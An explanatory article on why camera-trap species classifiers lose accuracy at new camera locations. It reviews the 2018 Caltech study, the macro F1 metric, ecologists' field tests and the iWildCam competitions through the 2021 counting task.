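# Why wildlife camera classifiers fail at new locations: evidence from iWildCam

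## Camera traps, species classifiers and unseen locations

A camera trap is a fixed camera triggered by heat or motion. Ecologists attach one to a tree or post for weeks, then use its photos to learn where threatened species live and when animals are active. A single study can run hundreds of cameras, so many projects now use a species classifier, a computer model that identifies the animal in a photo, for the first round of sorting. The classifier learns from photos that people have labelled, and its accuracy tends to fall sharply on photos from cameras that were not used in its training.

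Researchers began to measure that drop in 2018, when Beery, Van Horn and Perona published *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, a study of camera traps in the American Southwest. The annual iWildCam competitions started the same year and ran until 2022. In *WILDS* (2020), Koh, Sagawa and colleagues turned data from the 2020 competition into a benchmark, a public dataset with a fixed division into training and test photos. Much of the later work on training methods reports scores on this benchmark.

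### What the camera records

Most camera traps have a passive infrared sensor, which detects changes in the thermal radiation reaching it. According to *An improved camera trap for amphibians, reptiles, small mammals, and large invertebrates*, an animal typically has to be 2.7°C warmer than its surroundings and move across the sensor's field of view to trigger the camera. Wind in the vegetation or heat rising from the ground can trigger it when no animal is there, and a lizard at the same temperature as the rock beneath it may cross the scene without being photographed.

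An empty image is a photo with no animal in it. Most come from false triggers, and some from an animal that left the frame before the camera had finished shooting. *Snapshot Serengeti, high-frequency annotated camera trap images of 40 mammalian species* (Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues, 2015) describes 225 cameras spread over 1,125 square kilometres of Serengeti National Park in Tanzania, which had taken 1.2 million sets of pictures by May 2013. Only 322,653 of those sets, a little over a quarter, contained animals, even though the team had trimmed the tall grass, favoured trees with shade and set the sensors to low sensitivity. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) puts the empty share of camera-trap images at about 70%. Because empty images are so common, the iWildCam data treat "empty" as a separate class alongside the species.

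Camera traps also make the opposite error, taking no photo when an animal is present. *Limitations of recreational camera traps for wildlife management and conservation research* compared camera traps with cameras that took pictures at regular intervals and found that the traps missed up to 68% of the verifiable animal activity. No classifier can recover what the traps missed, and every score discussed below covers only the photos that were taken.

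One trigger usually produces a burst, a short sequence of photos. The settings vary by project. The Serengeti cameras took three photos within about a second, those in the 2018 Caltech study took one to five at roughly one per second, and those in *Data from three camera trapping pilots in the Amsterdam Water Supply Dunes* took five, 0.4 seconds apart. The photos in a burst are nearly identical. Biologists use the other frames in a burst when they label a photo, since a dark smear in one frame may be an obvious coyote in the next. This also introduces some labelling errors. Koh and colleagues note that some ecologists give every frame of a burst the same species label, including frames that the animal had already left.

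Night photos need a flash, and the type of flash changes how an animal looks. Infrared flash typically produces grey images and white flash produces colour ones. The Serengeti team started with infrared cameras, found the night pictures too poor and switched to white-flash cameras, which could take only one photo per trigger in the dark. The same zebra might therefore appear in three colour photos at noon and in only one, lit from the front, at midnight. A neighbouring project with infrared cameras would record it at night as a pale shape on black.

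Nobody frames camera trap photos, so an animal may fill the image with its flank or occupy a few pixels behind a bush. The background stays nearly constant because the camera does not move. The same trunk and slope appear in thousands of photos from one camera and in none from any other.

### Why a classifier has to work at new cameras

Camera traps can take thousands of images a day, and Beery, Cole and Gjoka (2020), in *The iWildCam 2020 Competition Dataset*, describe the time experts need to identify the species as a major bottleneck. The Serengeti project avoided this bottleneck with the help of more than 28,000 registered volunteers and some 40,000 unregistered ones, who together made 10.8 million classifications. Few projects can find that many volunteers. A classifier is the obvious alternative, but if people must label many photos from each new camera before the classifier works there,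 the project will have to repeat much of the labour whenever it adds a camera.

Some uses leave no time for labelling. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (Fergus, 2026) describes software that receives photos from cameras on the mobile network, runs a species model on a computer in the field and emails an alert. Five organisations in the United Kingdom and Kenya use it for purposes that include reducing conflict between people and elephants. Because an animal the model misses raises no alert, Fergus wants such models tested at sites outside their training data before anyone relies on them.

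The classifier's labels also have to be specific enough to act on. Fergus (2026) points out in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, a companion paper on British wildlife, that the law protects the native red squirrel and lists the grey squirrel as an invasive species, so a feeder that delivers contraceptive bait must admit greys and exclude reds. The close seasons for culling in England and Wales differ between kinds of deer, so a survey that reports only "deer" cannot support a lawful cull plan. A model that detects animals well at a new site but identifies them only broadly would not help with either task.

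Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, argue that computer-vision researchers have fixated on transfer between sites, whereas ecologists mostly want a model that stays accurate at one site while seasons, vegetation and migration change what the camera photographs. This seems right for a station that runs for years. But their procedure updates the model with labelled photos from the site itself, so someone has to keep labelling there, and a new station has no such photos at first. The disagreement is about emphasis, since they begin with the question of how well a model does at each site before any such update.

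### Training on cameras A to C, deploying at camera D

Suppose a reserve has camera A at a waterhole, camera B in open grassland and camera C on a forest track. The staff have labelled all the photos from these cameras and trained a classifier on them. Now they mount camera D beside a dry riverbed and want to use the classifier to identify the animals in its photos.

Each of the four sites is a *location*, the place where one camera trap stands. In WILDS each camera is also one *domain*, a source of data with its own scene, light and mix of species. Koh and colleagues represent each domain d as a probability distribution P_d over pairs of photo and label. The training photos come from a mixture of P_A, P_B and P_C, and the photos the staff care about come from P_D.

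The usual way to train is *empirical risk minimization*, or ERM, which is what "standard training" means from here on. Write x for a photo, y for its correct label and f for the classifier. A loss function ℓ gives a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. ERM looks for the classifier with the smallest average loss over all n training photos:

(1/n) · [ ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ) ]

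ERM pools the photos from A, B and C, and its formula doesn't include which camera took each one. If the waterhole supplied 8,000 of 10,000 photos, those photos carry 80% of the weight in the average loss. The formula also doesn't separate the animal from the background. If nearly all the impala photos were taken at the waterhole, relying on muddy water lowers the loss on them about as much as relying on horns, so ERM doesn't favor the horns.

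The staff can test the classifier in two ways. *In-distribution* (ID) testing uses new photos from cameras that were in the training set, here A, B and C. These photos should come from different days than the training photos, as in WILDS, and all photos from a burst must be in the same set, or the test will contain near-copies of training photos. *Out-of-distribution* (OOD) testing uses photos from a camera that was not in the training set, here D. The ID score estimates how well the classifier will do on further photos from the old cameras, and only the OOD score is relevant to how well it will do at the riverbed.

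Training and test photos can match more or less closely even when they come from the same camera. Beery and colleagues (2018) took training and ID test photos from alternating days, because splitting at a single date would have introduced seasonal differences in vegetation and species between the two sets.

If the classifier does worse at D, the reason may be that D supplied no training photos, or that D is a hard camera, with more night activity, say, or animals that keep their distance. Koh and colleagues therefore recommend, where feasible, keeping the test photos fixed and changing only the training set. The staff would train a second classifier on a mixture that includes some labelled photos from D, then compare both classifiers on the remaining photos from D. That takes many labels from the new camera, which people tend not to have. Comparing one classifier's ID and OOD scores needs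 fewer labels and is reasonable when many cameras are split at random between the two sides, since hard and easy cameras should then roughly balance, but with four cameras it could mislead badly.

The staff face a problem called *domain generalization*, which means training on several domains so that the model works on a new one, without any data from that new domain. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) contrasts it with unsupervised domain adaptation, in which unlabelled data from the new domain are available during training. The staff would be doing adaptation if they waited a month and included the unlabelled riverbed photos in training. A classifier that must work from the first night requires domain generalization, which can succeed only if something that holds across A, B and C also holds at D. An impala's outline is a plausible candidate. Methods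 for domain generalization differ mainly in what they assume to be constant and how they estimate it from the training cameras. ERM is the baseline for all of them, because the staff can always pool their photos and ignore which camera took each one.

The staff also have to choose training settings, such as how long to train. They can't pick whatever scores best on D, because then D would no longer be new. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call choosing by scores on D an oracle method and do not accept it as valid benchmarking. The staff can instead choose by the score on photos held back from A, B and C. They can also imitate the real task by training on A and B and scoring on C, then repeating this with each camera left out in turn. They average the three scores for each choice of settings and retrain on all three cameras with the settings that have the best average.

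### Precision, recall and macro F1

Accuracy, the share of photos with the correct label, is a poor guide when most photos are empty. The alternative starts from counts for each class. For impala, say, let TP (true positives) be the impala photos that the classifier labels impala, FP (false positives) the other photos that it labels impala, and FN (false negatives) the impala photos that it labels something else. Then:

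precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall) = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

Precision is the share of the classifier's impala labels that are right, and recall is the share of the impala that it finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low. *Macro F1* is the plain average of the F1 scores of all K classes:

macro F1 = (F1₁ + F1₂ + … + F1_K) / K

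An invented test set contains 1,000 photos from new cameras in Africa, where impala live, and Central America, where ocelots live. Of these, 900 are empty, 90 show impala and 10 show ocelots. The classifier labels every empty photo correctly. It labels 80 of the impala photos correctly and 10 as empty, and it labels all 10 ocelot photos as impala.

| True class | Labelled empty | Labelled impala | Labelled ocelot | Precision | Recall | F1 |
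|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty (900) | 900 | 0 | 0 | 900/910 = 98.9% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Impala (90) | 10 | 80 | 0 | 80/90 = 88.9% | 80/90 = 88.9% | 88.9% |
| Ocelot (10) | 0 | 10 | 0 | undefined (0/0) | 0% | 0% |

Accuracy is 980/1,000, or 98%. Macro F1 is (99.4 + 88.9 + 0)/3, about 63%. The classifier never predicted "ocelot", but this barely lowers its accuracy. A classifier that labelled everything "empty" would still reach 90% accuracy, but its macro F1 would be about 32%. Koh and colleagues use macro F1 as their main score because endangered species are rare by definition and often the most important to monitor accurately.

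Comparing macro F1 scores from different papers requires knowing how each was calculated. The `sklearn.metrics.f1_score` function in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, offers both a "macro" average, which is the unweighted mean above, and a "weighted" average, which weights each class by its number of photos. The weighted average in the example is 97.5%, which again hides the classifier's failure on ocelots. A second formula is also called macro F1. It averages precision and recall separately over the classes, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. According to *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019), the two formulas' results can differ by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and can rank classifiers differently. In the example, both give 62.8% if the ocelot's undefined precision counts as zero.

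Macro F1 has its own weakness, because a handful of photos can change it a lot. If the classifier had recognised five of the ten ocelots, accuracy would have risen from 98% to 98.5% and macro F1 from 63% to 86%. The score also depends on which species appear in the test set, since Koh and colleagues average only over the classes that occur there. Without the ten ocelot photos, the original classifier would have a macro F1 of 97%, though it still could not recognise an ocelot. A gap in macro F1 between old and new cameras can therefore come partly from which rare species happened to walk past which cameras.

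## The 2018 Caltech study and field tests at new sites

By 2018, one group had reached 94.9% accuracy on Snapshot Serengeti photos by combining several models. Beery and colleagues reviewed such work for *Recognition in Terra Incognita* and found no published result from a camera outside the training set. They built a dataset to measure how well classifiers perform on photos from new cameras.

### Twenty cameras in the American Southwest

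The US Geological Survey and the National Park Service supplied 243,187 images from 140 locations. Beery's team picked 20 locations in the American Southwest at random and named the subset Caltech Camera Traps-20, or CCT-20. The paper gives its size as 57,868 images, but Caltech's page for the dataset gives 57,864, which is also the sum of the training, validation and test sets. Each image is labeled with one of 15 animal classes or as "empty". Some classes are a single species, such as coyote, and others, such as "bird", cover many. Online workers drew a box around every animal, which later let the team train on the animal alone.

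Cameras in one region photograph much the same animals, so a failure at a new camera would not come from species missing from the training photos. The team used nine locations, again chosen at random, only for testing (23,275 photos). One more location supplied 1,725 validation photos, which the team used to decide when to stop training. At the remaining ten, the training locations, photos from odd days became the ID test set (15,827 photos). Photos from even days went into training (13,553) or a second validation set (3,484), with no burst split between the two. The paper calls the ten training locations "cis" and the other ten "trans".

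This design rules out most other explanations for a gap between the two test scores. Both test sets come from the same region, and the alternating days keep the seasons similar. The main remaining difference is whether a camera supplied training photos, though with only nine test cameras, the random draw could still have included more of the hard ones.

Splitting photos by alternating days also has a drawback, because an ID test photo may come from the day after a training photo, with the same vegetation and perhaps the same coyote. The ID error therefore measures how well a model does at a known camera when little has changed, and the model's error there could be higher a year later.

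### Classification error roughly doubled

The classifier was Inception-v3, an image network already trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photos. Beery and colleagues trained it further on whole images and, separately, on crops cut out along the workers' boxes. During training they saved two versions, one chosen using the validation set from the old cameras and one using the set from new cameras. Training for too long on the ten cameras is therefore unlikely to explain the gap.

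They report top-1 error, the percentage of images for which the model's highest-scoring class is wrong. On whole images, with "empty" as a sixteenth class, the error was 20.83% at seen locations and 41.08% at new ones. The team wondered whether having to decide if an animal was present at all had tied the model more closely to the training backgrounds. They removed the empty images, trained again on the 15 animal classes, and got almost the same errors. The full results without empty images are these:

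| How the test uses the burst | Input | Error at seen locations | Error at new locations | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each image alone | Whole image | 19.06% | 41.04% | 115% |
| Each image alone | Cropped animal | 8.14% | 19.56% | 140% |
| Most confident frame | Whole image | 17.70% | 34.53% | 95% |
| Most confident frame | Cropped animal | 7.06% | 15.77% | 123% |
| Any frame correct | Whole image | 14.92% | 28.69% | 92% |
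| Any frame correct | Cropped animal | 5.52% | 12.06% | 118% |

In the "most confident frame" rows, the model labels each burst with the class to which it assigned the highest confidence in any frame. The "any frame correct" rows count a burst as right if the model classified at least one frame correctly. Nobody could apply that rule in the field, because picking the right frame requires knowing the answer, but it shows the best result that any method of choosing one frame could reach.

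Cropping more than halved the error at new locations, to about the error rate for whole images at seen locations. The gap between seen and new locations shrank from 22 percentage points to 11, but the relative increase in error grew from 115% to 140% because the error at seen locations fell by a larger proportion. The percentage points matter more to a biologist who has to correct the mistakes, but the relative increase is a reason not to conclude that cropping removed the cause of the drop. A crop leaves out most of the scene, so scenery far from the animal cannot explain the whole gap.

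The results on cropped images also overstate how well a classifier would do in practice, because people drew the boxes. A working system needs a detector to draw them, and any animal the detector misses adds to the errors.

In their discussion, Beery and colleagues say error rises by 92% at new locations in what they call the best case, cropped animals with the most generous use of the burst. Their table gives 118% for that case and 92% for whole images. The table's error rates for that case, 5.52% and 12.06%, work out to a 118% increase.

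The model made some of its mistakes with high confidence. It labelled a bobcat at a new location "cat" in all three frames of a burst, with a mean confidence of 0.82. In another burst, it labelled a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose "raccoon" with a confidence of 0.84. The next frame showed only a blurry tail and the last was empty, so neither could help correct the error.

### Finding animals transferred better than naming them

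The team also trained detectors, models that draw a box around an animal without naming its species. They used two versions of Faster R-CNN, a standard design, each with a different image network. A predicted box counted as correct if its overlap with the hand-drawn box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered. The score is mean average precision (mAP), which summarises precision over all levels of recall and runs from 0 to 100.

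On single images, the two detectors scored 77.10 and 77.57 at seen locations and 70.17 and 71.37 at new ones. When the team kept only the most confident detection in each burst, the scores rose to 84.78 and 86.22 at seen locations and 84.09 and 85.44 at new ones, a gap of less than one point for each detector. If a detector's error is 100 minus its score, the error was about 30% higher at new locations on single images and 5% higher on bursts. The whole-image classifier's error was 115% higher on single images and 95% higher on bursts.

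The comparison is imperfect because the detectors had one class to learn and the classifier had 15. The detectors were also pretrained on a different dataset, and mAP and top-1 error measure different things. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that identifying species at new cameras was much harder for the models than detecting animals.

The detection scores also suggest that the nine test cameras were not simply harder. If animals there had been more distant or more poorly lit, the detectors should have done clearly worse on bursts too, and they did not. This check would miss cameras where the animals were easy to see but hard to tell apart.

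These detectors transferred well but were still too inaccurate to rely on. At a setting that found 95% of the animals, about 99 of every 100 boxes they drew were wrong (1% precision).

### What the controls rule out

Beery and colleagues checked whether the gap could come from a different mix of animals at the new cameras rather than from a failure to recognise individual species. The species distributions of the two test sets were similar overall, so they concluded that the mix probably does not account for the loss. However, their comparison pooled the cameras, and each camera had its own lopsided mix, so a model could still have learned to expect a particular species in a particular scene.

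The team also tested whether the gap came from having too few photos per camera. They trained the cropped-animal classifier on a quarter, a half and all of the images from each training location, and accuracy at new locations was 80.6%, 83.0% and 83.4%. The first doubling added 2.4 points and the second only 0.4, so collecting more photos at the same ten sites would probably not have closed the gap. The exact figures are less certain than the trend, because the main table implies an accuracy of 80.4% for the same task with all the data, and the supplement does not explain the three-point difference.

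The team then trained on 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 locations. For a given number of training images, the error at new locations stayed roughly stable, at least from two locations upwards. The gap is therefore unlikely to come from using ten training cameras instead of five. The test results also stayed fairly stable when the team repeated the experiment with two other validation locations, so the gap does not seem to depend on which camera's images they used to decide when to stop training.

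Extra cameras helped surprisingly little, given that they add more varied backgrounds, but ten is still very few. Beery and colleagues expected the gap to narrow with far more training locations. They kept the number small on purpose, to study projects with labels from only a handful of sites. Their experiment cannot show how the error would fall with a hundred or three hundred cameras, or whether it would ever match the error at seen locations. Nine test cameras in one dry region also give little idea of how much the drop varies from camera to camera, and none of how large it would be in a rainforest. The one remedy they tried, adversarial training meant to make the model ignore which camera took a photo, brought no improvement.

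The paper's estimate that new locations need 20 times as much training data comes from a different analysis. The team plotted each class's error against its number of training images and fitted lines to the results. Error here is one minus the area under the precision–recall curve, so the percentages are not comparable with those in the table above. According to the fitted lines, 500 training images of a class bring the error at seen locations down to 5.33% for cropped animals and 18% for whole images. At new locations, it takes 10,000 images to reach the same error.

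The lines have an average r² of 0.261, so the number of training images accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in error. A class with 10,000 images would make up nearly three-quarters of the training set, so for most classes the lines probably extend well beyond the data. The lines also compare common classes with rare ones, which may differ in other ways, such as how easy the animal is to recognise. The experiment with a quarter, half and all of the images changed the amount of data directly, and the last doubling brought little gain. The 20-fold figure is therefore better read as a rough measure of how far apart the two test settings were than as a guide to what 20 times as many photos from the same cameras would achieve.

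### Ecologists' tests at other sites

Meanwhile, ecologists were training classifiers on far larger collections. In *Machine learning to classify animal species in camera trap images*, Tabak, Norouzzadeh and colleagues (2019) reported that their model identified species with 98% accuracy in images from the United States and 82% in images from Canada. It correctly identified 94% of the images from Tanzania that contained an animal.

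*Three critical factors affecting automated image species recognition performance for camera traps* (Schneider, Greenberg and colleagues, 2020) reports that the training set held more than three million North American images in 27 classes, and that the Canadian test covered four hoofed species at a single location. The 16-point drop is smaller than the 22-point drop in the Caltech study, but a test on four species gives little information about the other classes, and a result from one site depends heavily on the site chosen. The Tanzanian figure measures only how well the model detects whether an animal is present, and its high value fits the Caltech finding that detection transfers better than species identification.

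In *Identifying animal species in camera trap images using deep learning*, Willi, Pitman and colleagues (2019) used volunteers' labels to train classifiers on four datasets. Schneider and colleagues credit these classifiers with high performance, but the only earlier accuracy they quote for an unseen site is the one from Canada. They considered one unseen site too little evidence and ran a broader test.

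Parks Canada gave Schneider's team 47,279 images from 36 locations in Alberta, in forest, on open plains, along rivers and on cliffs. The images fall into 55 classes, some of which are human activities such as hiking. The team trained six network designs on them. To measure accuracy at locations seen in training, they trained on a random 90% of the images and tested on the rest. To measure it at new locations, they divided the 36 sites into five groups and held out each group in turn for testing. The best single network, DenseNet201, fell from 95.6% accuracy at seen locations to 68.7% at new ones. All six networks scored at least 91% at seen locations and below 69% at new ones. Combining the six networks' predictions by vote gave 95.9% at seen locations and 71.2% at new ones.

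The 27-point drop probably overstates the effect of location. The cameras took bursts of five photos one second apart, and the random split assigned images individually, so near-copies of training photos in the test set would make the 95.6% too high. Some species, such as Canada geese, also appeared only at certain locations. When those locations were held out, the model had no training photos of those species and could not have recognised them.

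In the Canadian test, DenseNet201's accuracy had a standard deviation of 5.7 points across the five groups of held-out sites. Accuracy on a single split, like the one at Caltech, could therefore be several points higher or lower just because of which cameras are in the test set. Schneider and colleagues recommended that every ecological paper report accuracy at both seen and held-out locations.

### Field tests up to 2026

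Not everyone followed that advice. *Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop* (Alsini, 2026) reviewed 201 journal articles published from 2020 onwards. Of these, 124 (62%) tested a model on any data beyond its training data. Only 61 held out whole sites, and another 61 tested only on a random split of the same material. The share that tested more widely did not rise over the period.

Where researchers did measure the drop, it ranged from about six points to nearly seventy. Some of the tests in Alsini's review show how much the size depends on the circumstances:

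| Model and test | Familiar data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Detector and classifier from one temperate forest, moved to semi-arid heathland | 96% accuracy | 47% accuracy |
| Classifier for 45 species in Ohio, tested on Caltech Camera Traps | 85.3% | 58.2% |
| Classifier for Arctic small mammals, moved to two new study areas | 98.2% accuracy | 82.1% accuracy |
| European classifier with 88 classes, at two unseen forest sites | 97.9 mAP | 90.4 mAP in Germany, 82.8 in Poland |
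| European classifier with 26 classes, at unseen sites | 97.3% balanced accuracy | 93.6% of images |
| Vision-language model, from African to American images | 84.8% | 16.2% |

The last row covers a much larger change of location than the Caltech study did. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* kept the region fixed, but researchers now also use its photos to test transfer between continents. *WildIng* (2026), for example, pairs them with images from Snapshot Serengeti, so the habitat and animals change along with the camera. Beery and colleagues noted in their 2019 paper on image-review pipelines that a new region can also have species the model has never seen, which makes accuracy fall further. A drop in accuracy between continents therefore reflects more than the effect of a new camera.

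Classifiers trained on photos from many places tend to have smaller losses at new sites. Several partner organisations contributed to the European classifier with 26 classes, which lost only a few points on 213,059 images from unseen sites. A classifier for 26 Central African species gave estimates of species richness and activity that matched those from expert labels at 227 independent camera stations. Its estimates of occupancy, the share of sites a species uses, matched for three of the four species examined, but not for chimpanzees. On the heathland where the single-forest model did no better than chance, MegaDetector, a general animal detector trained on images from around the world, found animals with 99% precision and 98% recall.

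Classifiers with good average results still made serious errors on particular species. The European classifier with 26 classes found only 67% of the squirrels at unseen sites. Of the images it labelled "ibex", 45% showed an ibex. Of those it labelled "wolf", 69% showed a wolf, so nearly one in three wolf records would be false in a survey that used the labels unchecked.

A camera's images can also become less like the training data over time. At fixed watering sites in Texas, researchers trained a model in 2017 to detect whether an animal was present, then tested it on images from the same sites in 2019. The share of animals it found fell from 87% to 81.4%, and the share of animal-free images it correctly rejected fell from 96% to 77.7%. The Caltech error at seen locations does not reflect such changes, so it is probably lower than a project should expect from a model it uses unchanged for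 years.

Alsini's numbers can't be used to calculate an average drop, because the studies use different metrics and the review leaves out conference papers, where much of the computer-vision work appears. One person screened the studies with help from an AI tool. Some of the larger drops may also be partly due to leakage between training and test sets, as in the Canadian study. One insect detector scored 96.1 mAP on its source test set and 25.8 in a later field deployment. The researchers attributed the fall partly to different insects and encroaching vegetation, and partly to their removal of near-duplicate frames, which the earlier split had shared between training and test.

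The later tests agree with the Caltech study that accuracy usually falls at new sites, often by a lot. They also give indirect support to the expectation in that study that the gap narrows with many more than ten training locations. Schneider and colleagues likewise attributed Tabak's smaller drop to the greater number of backgrounds in millions of training images. But the broadly trained models also differ from the narrow ones in region, species, design and test method, so comparing them cannot show how much of their advantage came from the number of cameras.

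## The iWildCam competitions, 2018 to 2022

The Caltech study tested its models on nine cameras in one dry region. From 2018 to 2022, Beery and her fellow organisers ran iWildCam, a yearly public contest with much larger test sets. It ran on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Entrants received labelled photos from one set of cameras and unlabelled photos from another, and Kaggle scored their predictions for the second set.

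The organisers changed the task almost every year, and the region and metric changed too, so scores from different rows of this table cannot be compared:

| Year | Task | Training cameras | Test cameras | Metric | Organisers' baseline | A leading entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Animal or empty | 65 in the American Southwest | 65 others in the same region | Accuracy | 74.1% | 93.4% (1st of 10) |
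| 2019 | Species | 143 in the American Southwest | 100 in Idaho | Macro F1 | 0.125 | 0.228 (7th of 336) |
| 2020 | Species | 441 worldwide | 111 others | Accuracy | 62% | 78% (10th of 126) |
| 2021 | Species and number of animals per burst | 323 worldwide | 91 others | Counting error (lower is better) | 0.0348 | 0.0293 (1st of 42) |

### 2018: is there an animal in the photo?

Entrants in the first contest only had to predict whether a photo contained an animal. According to Caltech's data page, *Caltech Camera Traps (CCT)*, the training set had 106,428 images from 65 locations, the validation set had 12,719 images from ten more, and the test set had 124,040 images from another 65. *The iWildCam 2018 Challenge Dataset* (Beery, Mac Aodha and colleagues, 2019) reports a larger training set, a test set only about 1,500 images larger, and slightly different numbers of locations. All the cameras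 were in the American Southwest, so the test photos showed familiar animals, but at new locations with new backgrounds.

According to a Chinese summary of the rules on Tencent Cloud, entrants could start from a network pretrained on ImageNet or on iNaturalist, a website where volunteers post and identify wildlife photos, but could otherwise train only on the supplied images.

Stefan Schneider, who later led the Canadian test of six networks, won with 93.431% accuracy. He averaged the predictions of five copies of VGG16, an older image network, each trained from scratch at a different image size between 50 and 150 pixels. During training he flipped and blurred photos at random. He also tried AlexNet, GoogLeNet, DenseNet and ResNet, but VGG16 performed best. Another model, designed to remove associations with location, did not improve the result, much as adversarial training had failed in the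 Caltech study.

The organisers' baseline, a pretrained Inception-v3 using 299-pixel images, scored 74.1%. Schneider's entry used no pretraining and much smaller images, but made about a quarter as many errors. The two also differed in network design, number of models and blurring, and nobody reported testing these differences one at a time.

Both scores are closer to their natural limits than they look. *Efficient Method for Categorize Animals in the Wild* (Wu, Abuduweili and Tao, 2019) reports that more than 60% of the training images were empty in the same Caltech collection, which the organisers reused in 2019. If the test photos had a similar share of empty images, a program that always answered "empty" would have scored above 60%. The organisers also estimated that up to 5% of the labels were wrong, so some of Schneider's 6.6% error may come from the labels.

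### 2019: from the Southwest to Idaho

For the second contest, the organisers took the test images from a new region. The training set had 292,732 images from the Southwest, and the test set had 153,730 images from 100 locations in Idaho (Beery, Morris and Perona, 2019, *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset*). Of the eight test classes, deer, mountain lion and empty also occurred in the Southwest photos, but moose, elk, wolf, black bear and pronghorn did not. A classifier trained only on the Southwest photos could therefore score above zero on at most three classes, which caps its macro F1 over the eight test classes at 3/8, or 0.375.

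Entrants could supplement the Southwest training photos with iNaturalist photos of species the organisers considered likely to live in Idaho, and with computer-generated animals from a Microsoft simulator. The organisers also supplied an animal detector and the boxes it produced for every image. Their baseline, an image network trained on whole photos from both the Southwest and iNaturalist, reached a macro F1 of 0.125 and an accuracy of 27.6%.

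The rules prohibited labelling the test photos by hand but allowed entrants to run the detector on them or cluster them automatically. Any team that used the results in training was doing unsupervised domain adaptation, so its score would overstate how well the model works on a newly installed camera, before there are photos from that camera to train on.

Wu and colleagues finished seventh of 336 teams with a macro F1 of 0.228, so the winner scored at least that. They detected animals with Faster R-CNN, cropped the photos to the boxes and classified the crops. They trained three networks, ran each on three versions of every test image (the original, one with stronger local contrast and one in grey) and averaged the nine sets of predictions. The average scored only 0.003 higher than the best single combination of network and image version, the small EfficientNet-B0 with stronger contrast,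 which scored 0.225. The larger EfficientNet-B3 reached 0.201 and ResNet-101 reached 0.179.

The team also classified whole photos without detecting the animals first, and the best macro F1 was 0.132. This was almost 0.1 lower than with cropping, but the whole-photo entry also used four other networks, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of cropping. Balancing the classes in the training data lowered the whole-photo score to 0.121. Wu and colleagues suggest that balancing moved the class proportions in the training data further from those at the test cameras.

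In another attempt, they grouped eight uncommon species into two broad classes and used a second model to identify the species in photos assigned to those classes. The first version did not classify any test photo as empty. After they added a separate model to detect empty images, the system scored 0.154. They ran out of time to find which part of the system was at fault.

### 2020: species at new cameras around the world

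The 2020 contest returned to testing classifiers on familiar species at new cameras, on a much larger scale. The Wildlife Conservation Society supplied 217,959 training images from 441 locations and 62,894 test images from 111 others, according to a contest notice on WILDLABS, a conservation technology forum. The species at the training and test cameras overlapped but were not identical.

The organisers again allowed iNaturalist photos and supplied MegaDetector's boxes. They also added satellite images of the land around each camera, hoping that habitat would help predict species. Each location had 39 to 406 image patches taken by the Landsat 8 satellite from 2013 to 2019. Each patch covered a square about six kilometres across at 30 metres per pixel. The organisers shifted the patches slightly to keep the cameras' exact positions secret.

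Megvii Research Nanjing won. Its method of combining predictions is known from later work, and the tenth-placed entrant of 126 described a very similar system in *Classifying animals on camera traps using deep learning* (2020). A typical leading entry had five steps:

1. *Detect.* MegaDetector draws boxes around possible animals. The tenth-placed entrant kept boxes with a confidence above 30%.
2. *Crop.* The program cuts out each box, which removes most of the background.
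3. *Classify.* One network assigns a probability to each species from the whole photo, and another does so from the crop. The tenth-placed entrant used a ResNet50 for each, with images of only 128 by 128 pixels.
4. *Combine the two answers.* The tenth-placed entrant gave the whole photo a weight of 0.3 and the crop 0.7. Megvii used the same split, divided between each image and its mirror image: 0.15 for the whole photo, 0.15 for its mirror image, 0.35 for the crop and 0.35 for the mirrored crop.
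5. *Combine over the burst.* The program groups photos by location and time, then gives every photo in a burst the same label. The tenth-placed entrant used the most common label in the burst.

Suppose the whole-photo network gives impala a probability of 0.7 and zebra 0.2, perhaps because the photo shows a waterhole like one with many impala in the training photos. The crop network gives impala 0.3 and zebra 0.6. With a weight of 0.3 on the whole-photo network and 0.7 on the crop network, impala gets 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42 and zebra gets 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.48, so the program labels the photo "zebra". When the detector found no box, the tenth-placed entry used the whole-photo network's prediction alone.

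This entrant's whole-photo model reached 68% accuracy, and the full system reached 78%. The ten-point gain came from the crop model and, apparently, the vote over the burst, but the write-up doesn't separate their contributions. The entrant also reported that doubling the crop size to 256 pixels brought no improvement. Beery and colleagues' paper on the 2020 data gives the organisers' baseline as 62%, and the winner must have scored at least 78%.

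These percentages show little about rare species. The 2021 contest reused most of the same photos, and about half of them were empty. If the 2020 test set was similar, always answering "empty" would have scored about 50%. A species with 20 photos in the test set could change accuracy by at most 0.03 percentage points, so a team would have gained almost nothing by learning to recognise it.

### 2021 and 2022: counting animals across a burst

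To estimate the size of a population, ecologists need to know how many animals passed the camera. In 2021 the organisers asked entrants to count the individuals of each species in each burst. Beery, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *The iWildCam 2021 Competition Dataset*, describe 203,314 training images from 323 locations and 60,214 test images from 91 others, spread over 12 countries. They removed photos of any species that occurred only at the test cameras, so, unlike in 2019, every species in the test images also appeared in the training images.

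The training photos had species labels but no counts, because most camera-trap collections have none. Between 3 and 30 people counted the animals in each test burst, and the final count was a vote weighted by how well each person had done on bursts that experts had labelled. Entrants received approximate camera coordinates and a model that traces an animal's outline inside a box, as well as the iNaturalist and satellite images.

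The same animal can appear in several photos of a burst, so adding up the boxes can overcount the animals. In the organisers' example, the second and third photos of a burst each show five baboons, but one baboon in the second has left by the third and a new one has arrived, so the correct count is six. Taking the largest number of boxes in any photo gives five, and adding up the boxes counts most of the baboons at least twice.

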